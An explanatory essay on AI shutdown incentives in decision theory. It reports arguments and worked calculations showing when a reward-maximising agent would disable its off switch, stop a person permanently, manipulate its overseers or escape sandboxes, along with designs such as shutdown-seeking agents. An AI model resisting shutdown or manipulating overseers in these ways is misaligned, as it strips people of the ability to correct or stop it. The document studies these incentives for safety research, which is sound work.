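# Is a rational agent with a fixed reward function indifferent to its own shutdown? The role of expected utility maximisation

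## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A rational agent with a fixed reward function is generally not indifferent to its own shutdown. "Rational" here means that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent is indifferent to shutdown only in the special case where its expected utility is the same whether it keeps running or stops.

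The question belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and to research on AI safety, where it bears on how far people can rely on an off switch. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, people who fear an AI catastrophe face the objection that somebody could simply turn a misbehaving system off. They reply that it may be hard to design an agent that shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad thinks that existing arguments for this reply need substantial further assumptions and evidence. The question of indifference is narrower, since it concerns what an idealised agent prefers, and the answer does not settle how any existing AI system behaves. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, grants the worry that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current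 language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as "maximise expected utility".

### Where the question comes from

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC Third Programme on 15 May, Alan Turing (1951) supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. He said that people could perhaps keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humanity would feel greatly humbled even so. He made the remark about power in passing and did not ask whether a machine might have a reason to keep people away from the power supply. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quoted the remark in *The Off-Switch Game* and took up that question.

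By then several scientists had said publicly that the worry was misplaced. In 2015 the website Edge collected short essays on machines that think. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) wrote that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". He argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that machines do not naturally want either. He allowed one exception, for machines that had to compete for electricity or fuel and could alter their own behaviour. These might become self-interested, though people would have to set that in motion. In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015) argued similarly that evolution did not design the computer, so it does not care about survival or anything else.

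Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the view more sharply, as the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. For this they cite a September 2015 Business Insider interview with Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research, titled *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. LeCun was correcting misconceptions about emotions in machines. He saw no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy, but he did not mention off switches. LeCun (2019) again wrote about instincts in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that AI never needed to evolve and so developed no survival instinct.

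Others disagreed at the time. InsideSources reported that at a debate in Washington in June 2015, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that powerful machines could be dangerous if they worked out how to avoid being turned off. Russell later co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

Pagel, Baumeister and LeCun all denied that a machine has a drive to survive unless people put one there. A further question is whether a machine without that drive still has something to lose by being shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that it often does, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

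### Rewards, utilities and the off state

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to make the total large. For example, the rule for a robot that waters seedlings in a greenhouse might give 1 for each tray it waters and 0 for everything else. The robot's tank holds enough water for one tray, so it has to refill after every tray.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each whole outcome, including outcomes in which the agent is off. Suppose forty trays need water today and somebody switches the robot off at noon, after it has watered twenty. The robot's total reward is 20 whether or not a gardener waters the other twenty by hand, because the reward function counts only the robot's own watering. A utility function that counts wet trays at nightfall gives 40 if the gardener steps in and 20 if nobody does. Total reward is one possible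 utility function, but an agent can have others, and some assign high values to outcomes in which the agent has stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that expected utility theory does not require self-interested preferences, so a father can prefer sacrificing his own life to letting his child die.

An agent uses *expected utility* to choose between actions when it is unsure which outcome each will bring. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella because 5 is greater than 4. An *expected utility maximiser* always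 chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the same three outcomes have utilities of 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry and free), the walker ranks them as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding the same number to every utility never changes a decision, and neither does multiplying every utility by the same positive number. So when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give shutdown a utility of 0, they are choosing the zero point of the scale, and the 0 does not mean that the agent finds shutdown neutral.

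The usual model for choices that unfold over time is a *Markov decision process*. It specifies the states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A simple version of the greenhouse has three states: tank full, tank empty, and off. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "water when the tank is full, refill when it is empty".

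A *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. If the robot starts with a full tank and follows the policy above, it earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the discounted total is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²).

This is about 5.3 when γ = 0.9 and about 50 when γ = 0.99. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, so it has far more to gain or lose in the distant future.

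The *off state* is a state that the agent cannot leave, because every action there leads back to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent's first move takes it into a room on the left or the right, where it can still make further moves, or into a state where it remains shut down for good. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also treats the impossibility of escape as the key feature. In that paper's model, reaching the off state ends a run, but people can then decide what to do next and restart the machine for another run.

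*V_on*, the value of staying on, is the agent's expected utility if it keeps running. *V_off*, the value of being off, is its expected utility if somebody shuts it down. Modellers usually give the off state a reward of 0 at every step, though they could choose another value. With that reward, for the greenhouse robot with a full tank and γ = 0.9, V_on is about 5.3 and V_off is 0.

### Survival, indifference and interference

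People often conflate three claims about an agent: that it has no built-in wish to survive, that it is indifferent to shutdown, and that it has no reason to interfere with its off switch.

An agent has no built-in preference for survival if neither its reward function nor its utility function assigns value to running for its own sake. The greenhouse robot has no such preference, since its reward function depends only on trays.

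An agent is *indifferent to shutdown* if V_on = V_off, in which case it would give up nothing to change the chance of being shut down. The greenhouse robot is not indifferent, because 5.3 is more than 0. It does better by running even though it has no wish to survive. It would be indifferent if, for example, its utility function counted wet trays and it were certain that a gardener would finish the job just as well.

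Whether an agent interferes with its shutdown depends on what it can do as well as what it prefers. The *incentive to avoid shutdown* is the expected utility an agent gains by lowering the chance of being shut down. An agent can have such an incentive in principle and still have no reason to touch the switch. If the switch is in a locked office, the greenhouse robot cannot change the chance that somebody presses it. If the robot could jam the switch, but doing so would take so long that it lost more watering than it saved, it would do better to leave the switch alone. In both cases V_on is still greater than V_off.

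An agent's preferences may also depend on whether someone has made a request. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. He explains the dog's obedience by distinguishing unconditional preferences from conditional ones, such as the dog's preference for dropping the thing if his owner has asked. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep running but stop when told to.

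An agent that is indifferent to shutdown (V_on = V_off) gains nothing by protecting its shutdown switch, so it might cut the switch's cable if the cable lay between it and a tray.

Researchers differ on which behaviours count as "interfering". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose version of the problem Thorstad adapts, asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button and that doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* lets an agent resist for a while, or improperly influence the people who decide, provided that it shuts down later. A stricter notion from Carey and Everitt (2023), "shutdown instructability", rules this out.

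The broadest term is *corrigible*, which describes an agent that tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the shutdown problem in 2015, also required that a corrigible agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers, that it tend to repair safety measures that break, and that it preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

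### A fixed reward and a known reward

A reward function is *fixed* if it does not change over time. It is *known* if the agent has no uncertainty about it, so nothing the agent observes can change its estimate. An agent can be uncertain about a fixed reward function, although the phrase "fixed reward function" is easily read as implying that the function is also known. Neth uses the phrase for what developers, under the dominant approach, train AI agents to optimise, and observes that in many cases an agent can optimise it only if nobody switches the agent off.

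A reward can be fixed without the agent knowing what it is, as in an example that Neth takes from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob's reward is fixed in the sense that the value of the stay to Alice is already settled. But Rob does not know that value and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. This is *reward uncertainty*, in which the agent considers several reward functions possible and can learn which is right.

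A reward is "known" if the agent is certain of it, even if the agent is wrong. If Rob were certain that Alice valued the hotel at 60, its reward would count as known even if Alice hated the hotel. A reward can also be known without being fixed, as when a robot knows that it will get credit for watering until noon and for weeding afterwards.

Uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to an agent's behaviour if the agent cannot learn more about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall the standard result that an agent in a Markov decision process can replace its distribution over reward functions with their average and act exactly as before. Rob's average estimate of the hotel stay's value to Alice is 10. If Rob can only book or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0, Rob books, just as it would if it knew the stay was worth 10 to her.

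The result fails once the agent can observe something that bears on its reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person's use of the off switch can be such an observation. If Rob proposes the booking and Alice stops it, Rob has evidence that she did not want the hotel. *Deference* means leaving such decisions to Alice, including the decision to switch Rob off. Under conditions given in the paper, an uncertain agent does better by deferring than by acting on its own estimate. If Rob's reward is known, Alice's veto prevents the booking but cannot change what Rob takes it to be worth.

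## A coffee-fetching robot that knows its reward

In the simplest case, a robot's whole reward comes from delivering a cup of coffee, and the robot knows this. Stuart Russell used this example in his 2016 Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He wrote that such a robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead", even though a wish to survive is neither innate to the machine nor put there by people. The more usually quoted version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", comes from his book *Human Compatible*.

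Russell's essay does not work out how strong the incentive is, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

### What the robot will pay to disable its switch

Suppose the reward is 10 for delivering the coffee and 0 for anything else, and the robot always succeeds if it keeps running. Then V_on is 10 and V_off is 0. While the robot is on its way, a person will press the off switch with probability p. The robot can leave the switch alone, or it can disable the switch first, which reduces its reward by c, perhaps because it spills some coffee while jamming the switch.

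If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is

(1 − p)V_on + pV_off.

If it disables the switch, it is sure to keep running but pays the cost, so its expected utility is

V_on − c.

Disabling is better by the difference between the two:

V_on − c − (1 − p)V_on − pV_off = p(V_on − V_off) − c.

So the robot disables the switch exactly when

p(V_on − V_off) > c.

The left-hand side is the probability of a press multiplied by what the robot would lose from one. If p = 0.2, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and disabling it is worth 10 − c. The robot will therefore disable the switch if c is less than 2. If c = 1, disabling it is worth 9, which is more than 8. If c = 3, disabling it is worth only 7, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

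Nothing in the calculation assigns value to survival. V_on is larger than V_off only because of the coffee.

The person's reasons for pressing do not matter here either. A press is like a lightning strike, since it cannot change the robot's belief about the coffee's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison for a person who presses at random. They find that the robot never does better by waiting for her decision than by taking the better of two options, acting at once or switching itself off. They leave to future work the case where disabling the switch itself reduces utility.

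Her reasons for pressing the switch would matter if the robot's reward were the coffee's value to her. Suppose the robot is certain that this value is 10. If she always did what was best for herself, she would never press the switch, so p would be 0 and the robot would have no incentive to disable it. Such a robot has a reason to disable the switch only to the extent that it expects her to make a mistake.

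### Reward earned at every step

Many tasks have no single delivery at the end. Suppose the robot earns 1 unit of reward at every step for as long as it runs. Its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If somebody has one chance to press the switch, at the start, and does so with probability 0.2, a robot with γ = 0.9 will give up to 2 units of reward to prevent it, and a more patient robot with γ = 0.99 will give up to 20. If disabling the switch takes 5 units of reward, only the more patient robot will do it. Thornley's shutdown theorems relate patience to how much an agent will give up to resist shutdown, for a wider class of agents.

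The price rises further if the threat recurs. Let the person press with probability p before every step. The value V of leaving the switch alone then satisfies

V = (1 − p)(1 + γV), so V = (1 − p) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, this is about 2.9 for γ = 0.9 and about 3.8 for γ = 0.99. Disabling the switch for good would restore the full 10 or 100, so the robots will give up as much as about 7.1 and 96 units of reward, respectively, to do it. Even a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step roughly halves the patient robot's expected discounted reward, from 100 to just under 50. It would give up about 50 units to remove that recurring chance, but only 1 to remove a single 1 per cent chance.

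### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's conditions

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument eight years before Russell's essay, using a chess-playing robot, in a March 2008 talk transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If somebody turns the robot off or destroys it, he said, "it plays no more games of chess". Allowing this has very low utility by the robot's own standard, so the robot will act strongly to prevent it.

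Omohundro also argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems would come to behave like expected utility maximisers, because other ways of choosing waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A system that can modify itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. The inequality does not support this part of the argument, since it assumes a maximiser. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's claims, identifies a key assumption, that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related doubt, noting that an agent may lose little by having incoherent beliefs, and may save itself some effort, if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker.

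Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the chess robot. The robot then has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function counts only chess, so it puts no negative weight on murder. As in the calculation above, the threat recurs, so a permanent solution is worth far more than surviving one attempt.

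Bostrom's own version of the self-preservation argument, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is more guarded. He considers an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, such an agent can make its goal more likely to be achieved if it is still around. That gives it an instrumental reason to survive, meaning a reason that derives from another goal. He concludes that agents which don't value survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions". The inequality is consistent with this, because the degree can be very small. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a press, the coffee robot would give up no more than 0.01 of reward to prevent it.

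Bostrom also thinks Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", is misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### When the robot leaves the switch alone

Like the greenhouse robot, the coffee robot leaves the switch alone if it can't affect the switch or the person who presses it, or if disabling the switch would lose more expected reward than it would save.

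A robot may also have no representation of the switch. Its model of the world might contain rooms, cups and a coffee machine, but no person who can turn the robot off. It then plans as if p were 0, whatever the real chance of shutdown. The same is true of an ordinary chess program that models only the board and the pieces, so Omohundro's argument applies only to a chess robot that also models the room and the plug.

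A machine that carries coffee by following a fixed routine does not plan, so it never compares the value of being on with the value of being off. *Fetch the Coffee*, a response to the debate between Russell and LeCun described below, calls such a machine a "Javan Roomba" and sets it aside. It might spill hot coffee on someone, but the worry concerns agents with no hard-coded routine for fetching coffee. An agent that plans but discounts future reward steeply behaves almost as if it did not look ahead. If delivery is ten steps away and γ is 0.5, the coffee is worth about 0.01 at the start, and the robot would give up at most about 0.002 to avoid a 20 per cent chance of being switched off.

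The incentive can also disappear because somebody else will finish the job, like the gardener who waters the remaining trays. This requires a utility function over the state of the world. If the robot gets the 10 only by handing over the cup itself, V_off stays at 0 whatever others do. If coffee on the desk by nine is instead worth 10 whoever brings it, and a colleague would bring it with probability 0.9 after a shutdown, V_off is 9. The most utility the robot will give up to avoid shutdown then falls from 2 to 0.2 × (10 − 9) = 0.2. It falls to 0 if the colleague is certain to bring the coffee.

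Omohundro draws a different distinction in his 2008 talk. A chess robot will have some internal register that counts its wins, and if its goal is to maximise that number, it can increase the number without playing. He recommends writing the utility function in terms of what people want to happen in the world. That removes the robot's reason to alter the register, but a robot whose goal is to win games itself must still be running to do so.

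If the agent is software, a copy of it might also take over after a shutdown. Bostrom observes that an agent that can duplicate itself or switch bodies need not value any particular machine or running program very highly. It matters more to the agent that something with the same goal continues. Such an agent might accept the shutdown of one copy and still have a reason to prevent the shutdown of all of them.

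There are also goals for which being off is at least as good as being on, such as the goal of turning oneself off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) calls this goal "perverse" and considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems.

### The objection that people would have to build in a survival instinct

Omohundro writes that his nephew understood the argument at nine, but that many adults rejected it angrily. Some said Omohundro was anthropomorphising, and others said the argument applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones. Yann LeCun took a similar position in 2015. He saw no reason for machines to have self-preservation instincts, and he told Business Insider that AIs would not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them".

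Russell told Vanity Fair that LeCun's claim about self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false". In 2019 the two argued in a Facebook thread under LeCun's link to his article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the exchange. Russell described a Markov decision process in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent would necessarily press the button, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

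The inequality supports Russell's conclusion. If pressing the button loses the robot no reward, c is 0, and any positive p is enough. So if LeCun meant that a machine needs a built-in survival instinct to have any reason to avoid shutdown, he was wrong about machines that plan this way. But Russell's example is the most favourable case for his conclusion, because the button always works and pressing it loses no reward.

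Tony Zador, the neuroscientist who wrote the article with LeCun, objected on these grounds. He asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. His objection is easy to add to the calculation. Let r be the probability that an attempt on the switch ends with the robot off. The robot then tries only if

(p − r)(V_on − V_off) > c.

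If p is 0.2 and r is 0.3, resisting is worth at most 7 and leaving the switch alone is worth 8. Russell replied that he had been talking about the decision problem as he defined it. Both men were right, because Zador had changed the problem. Zador also suggested that a robot with unlimited powers would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

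LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them terrible objectives. Several of his replies can be checked against the inequality.

He said that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee. This is correct for a single cup, because after delivery the robot has no more reward to lose. But it still has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is on its way, and a robot that earns reward at every step always has such a reason.

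He also said that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, and his evidence was that orangutans, which are not social, do not try to dominate others. That may be true of animals, but an expected utility maximiser has no separate, weaker category for subgoals. It values avoiding a single possible press at exactly p(V_on − V_off), which is 0.01 in one example above and 20 in another.

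LeCun's main reply was that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective, much as carmakers fit brakes. A penalty k for disabling the switch changes the condition to p(V_on − V_off) > c + k. A penalty of 3 is enough to stop the coffee robot, whose incentive is 2, but if c is 0 it would not stop the patient robot facing a single threat, whose incentive is 20. The penalty also has to cover every way of achieving the same result. In the thread, Richard Mallah argued that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro had described a system that is designed to be averse to modifying itself and builds other agents to run the modified program instead. LeCun's safeguards may work, but by outweighing an incentive that nobody built in. How hard it is to get them right remained in dispute.

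LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective. That description puts the systems of 2019 among the machines that do not look ahead.

By the end of the thread, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that people must be able to update a machine's objective, because nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed one. But an update can stop the robot from fetching the coffee, just as a shutdown can. Omohundro's example is a chess player that should resist a change of goal if the change would make it play less chess.

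### Human override as a cost to any settled goal

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats shutdown and changes of goal together. It starts from people's standing power to modify, cap, suspend or end whatever an agent is doing. Let X* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever uses this power, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X* − d, where d = vL.

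For the coffee robot, X* is 10, v is 0.2 and L is 10, so d is 2 and the robot expects 8, as before. If people would merely make it deliver half a cup, L would be 5 and d would be 1. Clark acknowledges that the result is "nearly analytic" once its conditions hold, and that Omohundro, Bostrom and others had already described the incentive to avoid shutdown.

Clark's conditions require more than knowing the reward. The agent must hold its goal as "settled", meaning it expects no benefit from being overridden. A robot can be certain that coffee is worth 10 and still expect to benefit from being overridden. Suppose it takes the coffee to the wrong office 30 per cent of the time, and a supervisor redirects it whenever that happens. It expects a reward of 7 without her and 10 with her, so her power to override it is worth 3 to the robot. Clark also leaves out goals that an agent can delegate or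 achieve by starting a process that no longer needs it.

Even for a settled agent, the cost d does not determine what the agent will do. If no available action would reduce the cost by more than the action itself costs, Clark describes the agent as having a "regret" instead of an incentive. To compare possible responses, the paper calculates the net gain from each as

R = qΔ − c − s(d′ − d).

Here q is the probability that the response works, Δ is how much of d it recovers, c is its cost, s (Clark's p) is the probability that it provokes an override that would not otherwise have happened, and d′ is the expected loss from that override. Suppose the coffee robot's attempt to jam its switch has a 70 per cent chance of recovering the full 2, costs 0.5, and has a 20 per cent chance of provoking a certain shutdown. Then R = 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 × (10 − 2) = −0.7, so the robot does better to comply.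 Removing people altogether has a further disadvantage for the robot, because they supply power, hardware and maintenance. In Russell's example, the robot might reconsider if the human it can switch off also refills the coffee machine.

Clark's main contribution concerns agents whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent cannot gain by destroying humanity, but it might gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulation leaves only these overseers worse off, the harm barely reduces the total. Suppose manipulation would gain the agent 1 per cent of the maximum its goal could yield. Under Clark's assumptions, the overseers' lost welfare can deter it only if they make up at least 1 per cent of the population, or 80 million out of eight billion people.

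That figure depends on Clark's assumption, made without evidence, that the most the goal could yield equals the population's total welfare. The result fails if everyone is worse off when a system escapes accountability, because the harm then grows with the population. It also fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright instead of counting it as one loss among others.

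## Agents for which being off is worth as much as being on

The coffee robot protects its switch because V_on is greater than V_off. If V_on were less than V_off, the same calculation would give the robot a reason to cause its own shutdown. So the sign of V_on − V_off determines an agent's attitude to shutdown.

### A task with running costs

Suppose a robot's task takes five steps. The robot loses 1 unit of reward at each step and receives a final reward when it finishes. Rewards are not discounted, and the value of being off, V_off, is 0. If the final reward is 10, the value of staying on, V_on, is 10 − 5 = 5, and the robot avoids shutdown. If the final reward is 3, V_on is −2, so the robot will shut itself down if pressing the switch reduces its reward by less than 2. If the final reward is 5, V_on is 0 and the robot is indifferent.

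The robot that earns 3 seeks shutdown only because it can't avoid the running cost. If only working incurred the cost, the robot would refuse the task and stand idle. V_on would then be 0, and the robot would be indifferent to shutdown. An agent that can always idle at no cost has no reason to seek a shutdown worth 0.

The robot's attitude to shutdown also changes as the work goes on, because penalties it has already incurred no longer affect its choice. After one step, the robot that earns 5 has only four penalties left, so V_on rises to 1 and it begins to avoid shutdown. The robot that earns 3 seeks shutdown at the start, is indifferent after two steps and avoids shutdown after three. Each robot is indifferent only at the moment when its remaining penalties exactly equal its reward.

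### Adding a constant to the reward

If a designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, this cancels the running cost and raises V_on from −2 to 3 for the robot that earns 3. That robot now avoids shutdown instead of seeking it, although its task is the same. Subtracting 2 from every step's reward makes the robot that earns 10 seek shutdown instead of avoiding it, because its V_on falls from 5 to −5.

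The constant has this effect because the robot receives it only while it is on. Adding 5 to the utility of every whole outcome still doesn't change the robot's preferences, because the outcomes in which it is off gain 5 too.

| Payment for the task | V_on − V_off | After adding 1 to every step's reward | After adding 5 to every outcome's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
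| 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

Even a small constant matters to a patient agent with an endless task, because adding c to each step's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to V_on. When γ is 0.99, an extra 0.01 per step raises V_on by 1, so an agent whose V_on was −0.5 now has a V_on of 0.5 and switches from seeking shutdown to avoiding it.

### Death in a universal agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same effect in AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI, so researchers use it to reason about what an ideal agent would do. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. It predicts the next percept by averaging over a huge class of possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

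AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because no general procedure can tell which programs will stop producing output. This began as a technicality, but Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If AIXI gives one percept a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and all others 0, its estimated probability of death is 0.1. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions, which also describes a permanent shutdown.

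They then prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like an off state with a reward of 0, because a missing percept and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the expected total. So V_off is 0 even though no designer chose that value and the agent has no explicit representation of death.

The range of possible rewards then determines whether the agent seeks or avoids death. Martin and colleagues first consider a version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards can't be negative, and at least one available action has a value other than 0, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore change death from the worst possible result, when rewards are between 0 and 1, to the best, when they are between −1 and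 0. In most models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, this subtraction would make no difference. It matters here because the value of death stays at 0 while the rewards for staying alive fall.

AIXI itself doesn't know its environment, and it treats its own survival as evidence that the environment is safe. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models, one in which it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step and an otherwise identical one in which it can't die. After it survives 10 steps, the weight on the risky model has fallen to about 26 per cent, and after 50 steps to about 0.5 per cent. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky model, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever actions AIXI takes, its estimated probability of death tends to 0 even if the true probability does not.

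If death means that somebody presses an off switch, AIXI's estimate of the probability of a press shrinks as it keeps running. The amount it would give up to prevent a press also shrinks, although V_on is still greater than V_off. But AIXI can go on believing that actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it gets no evidence that they are safe. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

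### Designing an agent to want shutdown

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent for which death had higher expected utility than survival would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a design based on this idea. Their agent has shutdown as its only final goal, and barriers in its environment keep it from shutting down straight away. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer the agent access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so people discover that it had developed a dangerous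 ability.

Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent and everything else is worth 0. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of cracking the lock and a 95 per cent chance of earning access through work, it works. If its hacking improves enough to give it a 99 per cent chance of cracking the lock, it tries that instead. The agent works only to get shut down, much as the coffee robot stays on only to deliver coffee.

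Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could, for example, define it as the agent's use of computing power falling below a threshold. Shutdown as a goal also gives an agent less reason to keep gathering resources after it succeeds, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing further. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be quite certain it has made them, so it always has some reason to count again or make more.

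The design could still go wrong in training. An agent rewarded for pressing the shutdown button may come to value the pressing itself, and so have a reason to disable the button's effect in order to keep pressing it. An agent that regarded all its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that their agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Such an agent would accept shutdown without being fully corrigible, and it might do harm in order to be shut down.

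Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, also gives the agent a secondary goal of being helpful if it can't shut down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the shutdown button lies between them. If the agent has an ability that would worry people, it should be able to use that ability to reach the button quickly. For instance, designers could set up a public website that triggers shutdown after a single visit, in case the agent gains free access to the web. To guard against manipulation, they could let the agent out of the inner sandbox for solving puzzles about other minds, as long as these are easier than manipulating a person.

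An agent like this may waste time trying to escape. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that the agent soon does better by giving up and working. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 and an hour's work is worth 5. The agent will spend the hour trying to escape only if that raises its chance of shutdown by more than 5 percentage points. But if the agent puts shutdown ahead of any amount of work, even the smallest increase in that chance is enough.

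Conitzer also lists the assumptions that a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That system must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Developers might overlook a dangerous ability when they design the inner sandbox, or respond to each shutdown by making escape harder. People might also come to depend on a system that suddenly works out how to switch itself off.

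### How often being off comes out best

A designer can choose rewards that produce any attitude to shutdown. To see how often each attitude would arise without such a choice, suppose a patient agent cares only about the state it ends up in. It can shut down or go to any of n other end states, and the rewards of all n + 1 states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

An agent that stays on can choose any of n states. No state, including being off, has an advantage over the others, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Being off is therefore best with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 with one alternative, 1/10 with nine and 1/100 with ninety-nine. The off state is no worse on average than any other single state, but staying on is usually better because the agent can then pick the best of the n states.

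An exact tie has probability zero, because two independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide. On these assumptions, indifference to shutdown would practically never arise by accident. But if rewards are coarser, say 0 or 1 with equal probability for each state, the off state ties with the best alternative half the time, however many alternatives there are.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result without choosing a probability distribution. The proof starts from any reward function and considers its permutations, which are all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the end states are off, the kitchen and the library, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. The off state receives the 5 in two of the six permutations, so the other four favour staying on.

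The proof takes each permutation in which being off is best and swaps the off state's reward with that of another end state, which makes staying on best. Each permutation that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so those that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues are counting permutations in this way when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

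Their result on shutdown applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can observe its current state. The agent must follow an optimal policy that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. It must also be able to reach at least one state other than shutdown in which it can remain. If there are two or more such states, permutations that favour staying on outnumber the others for at least some reward functions.

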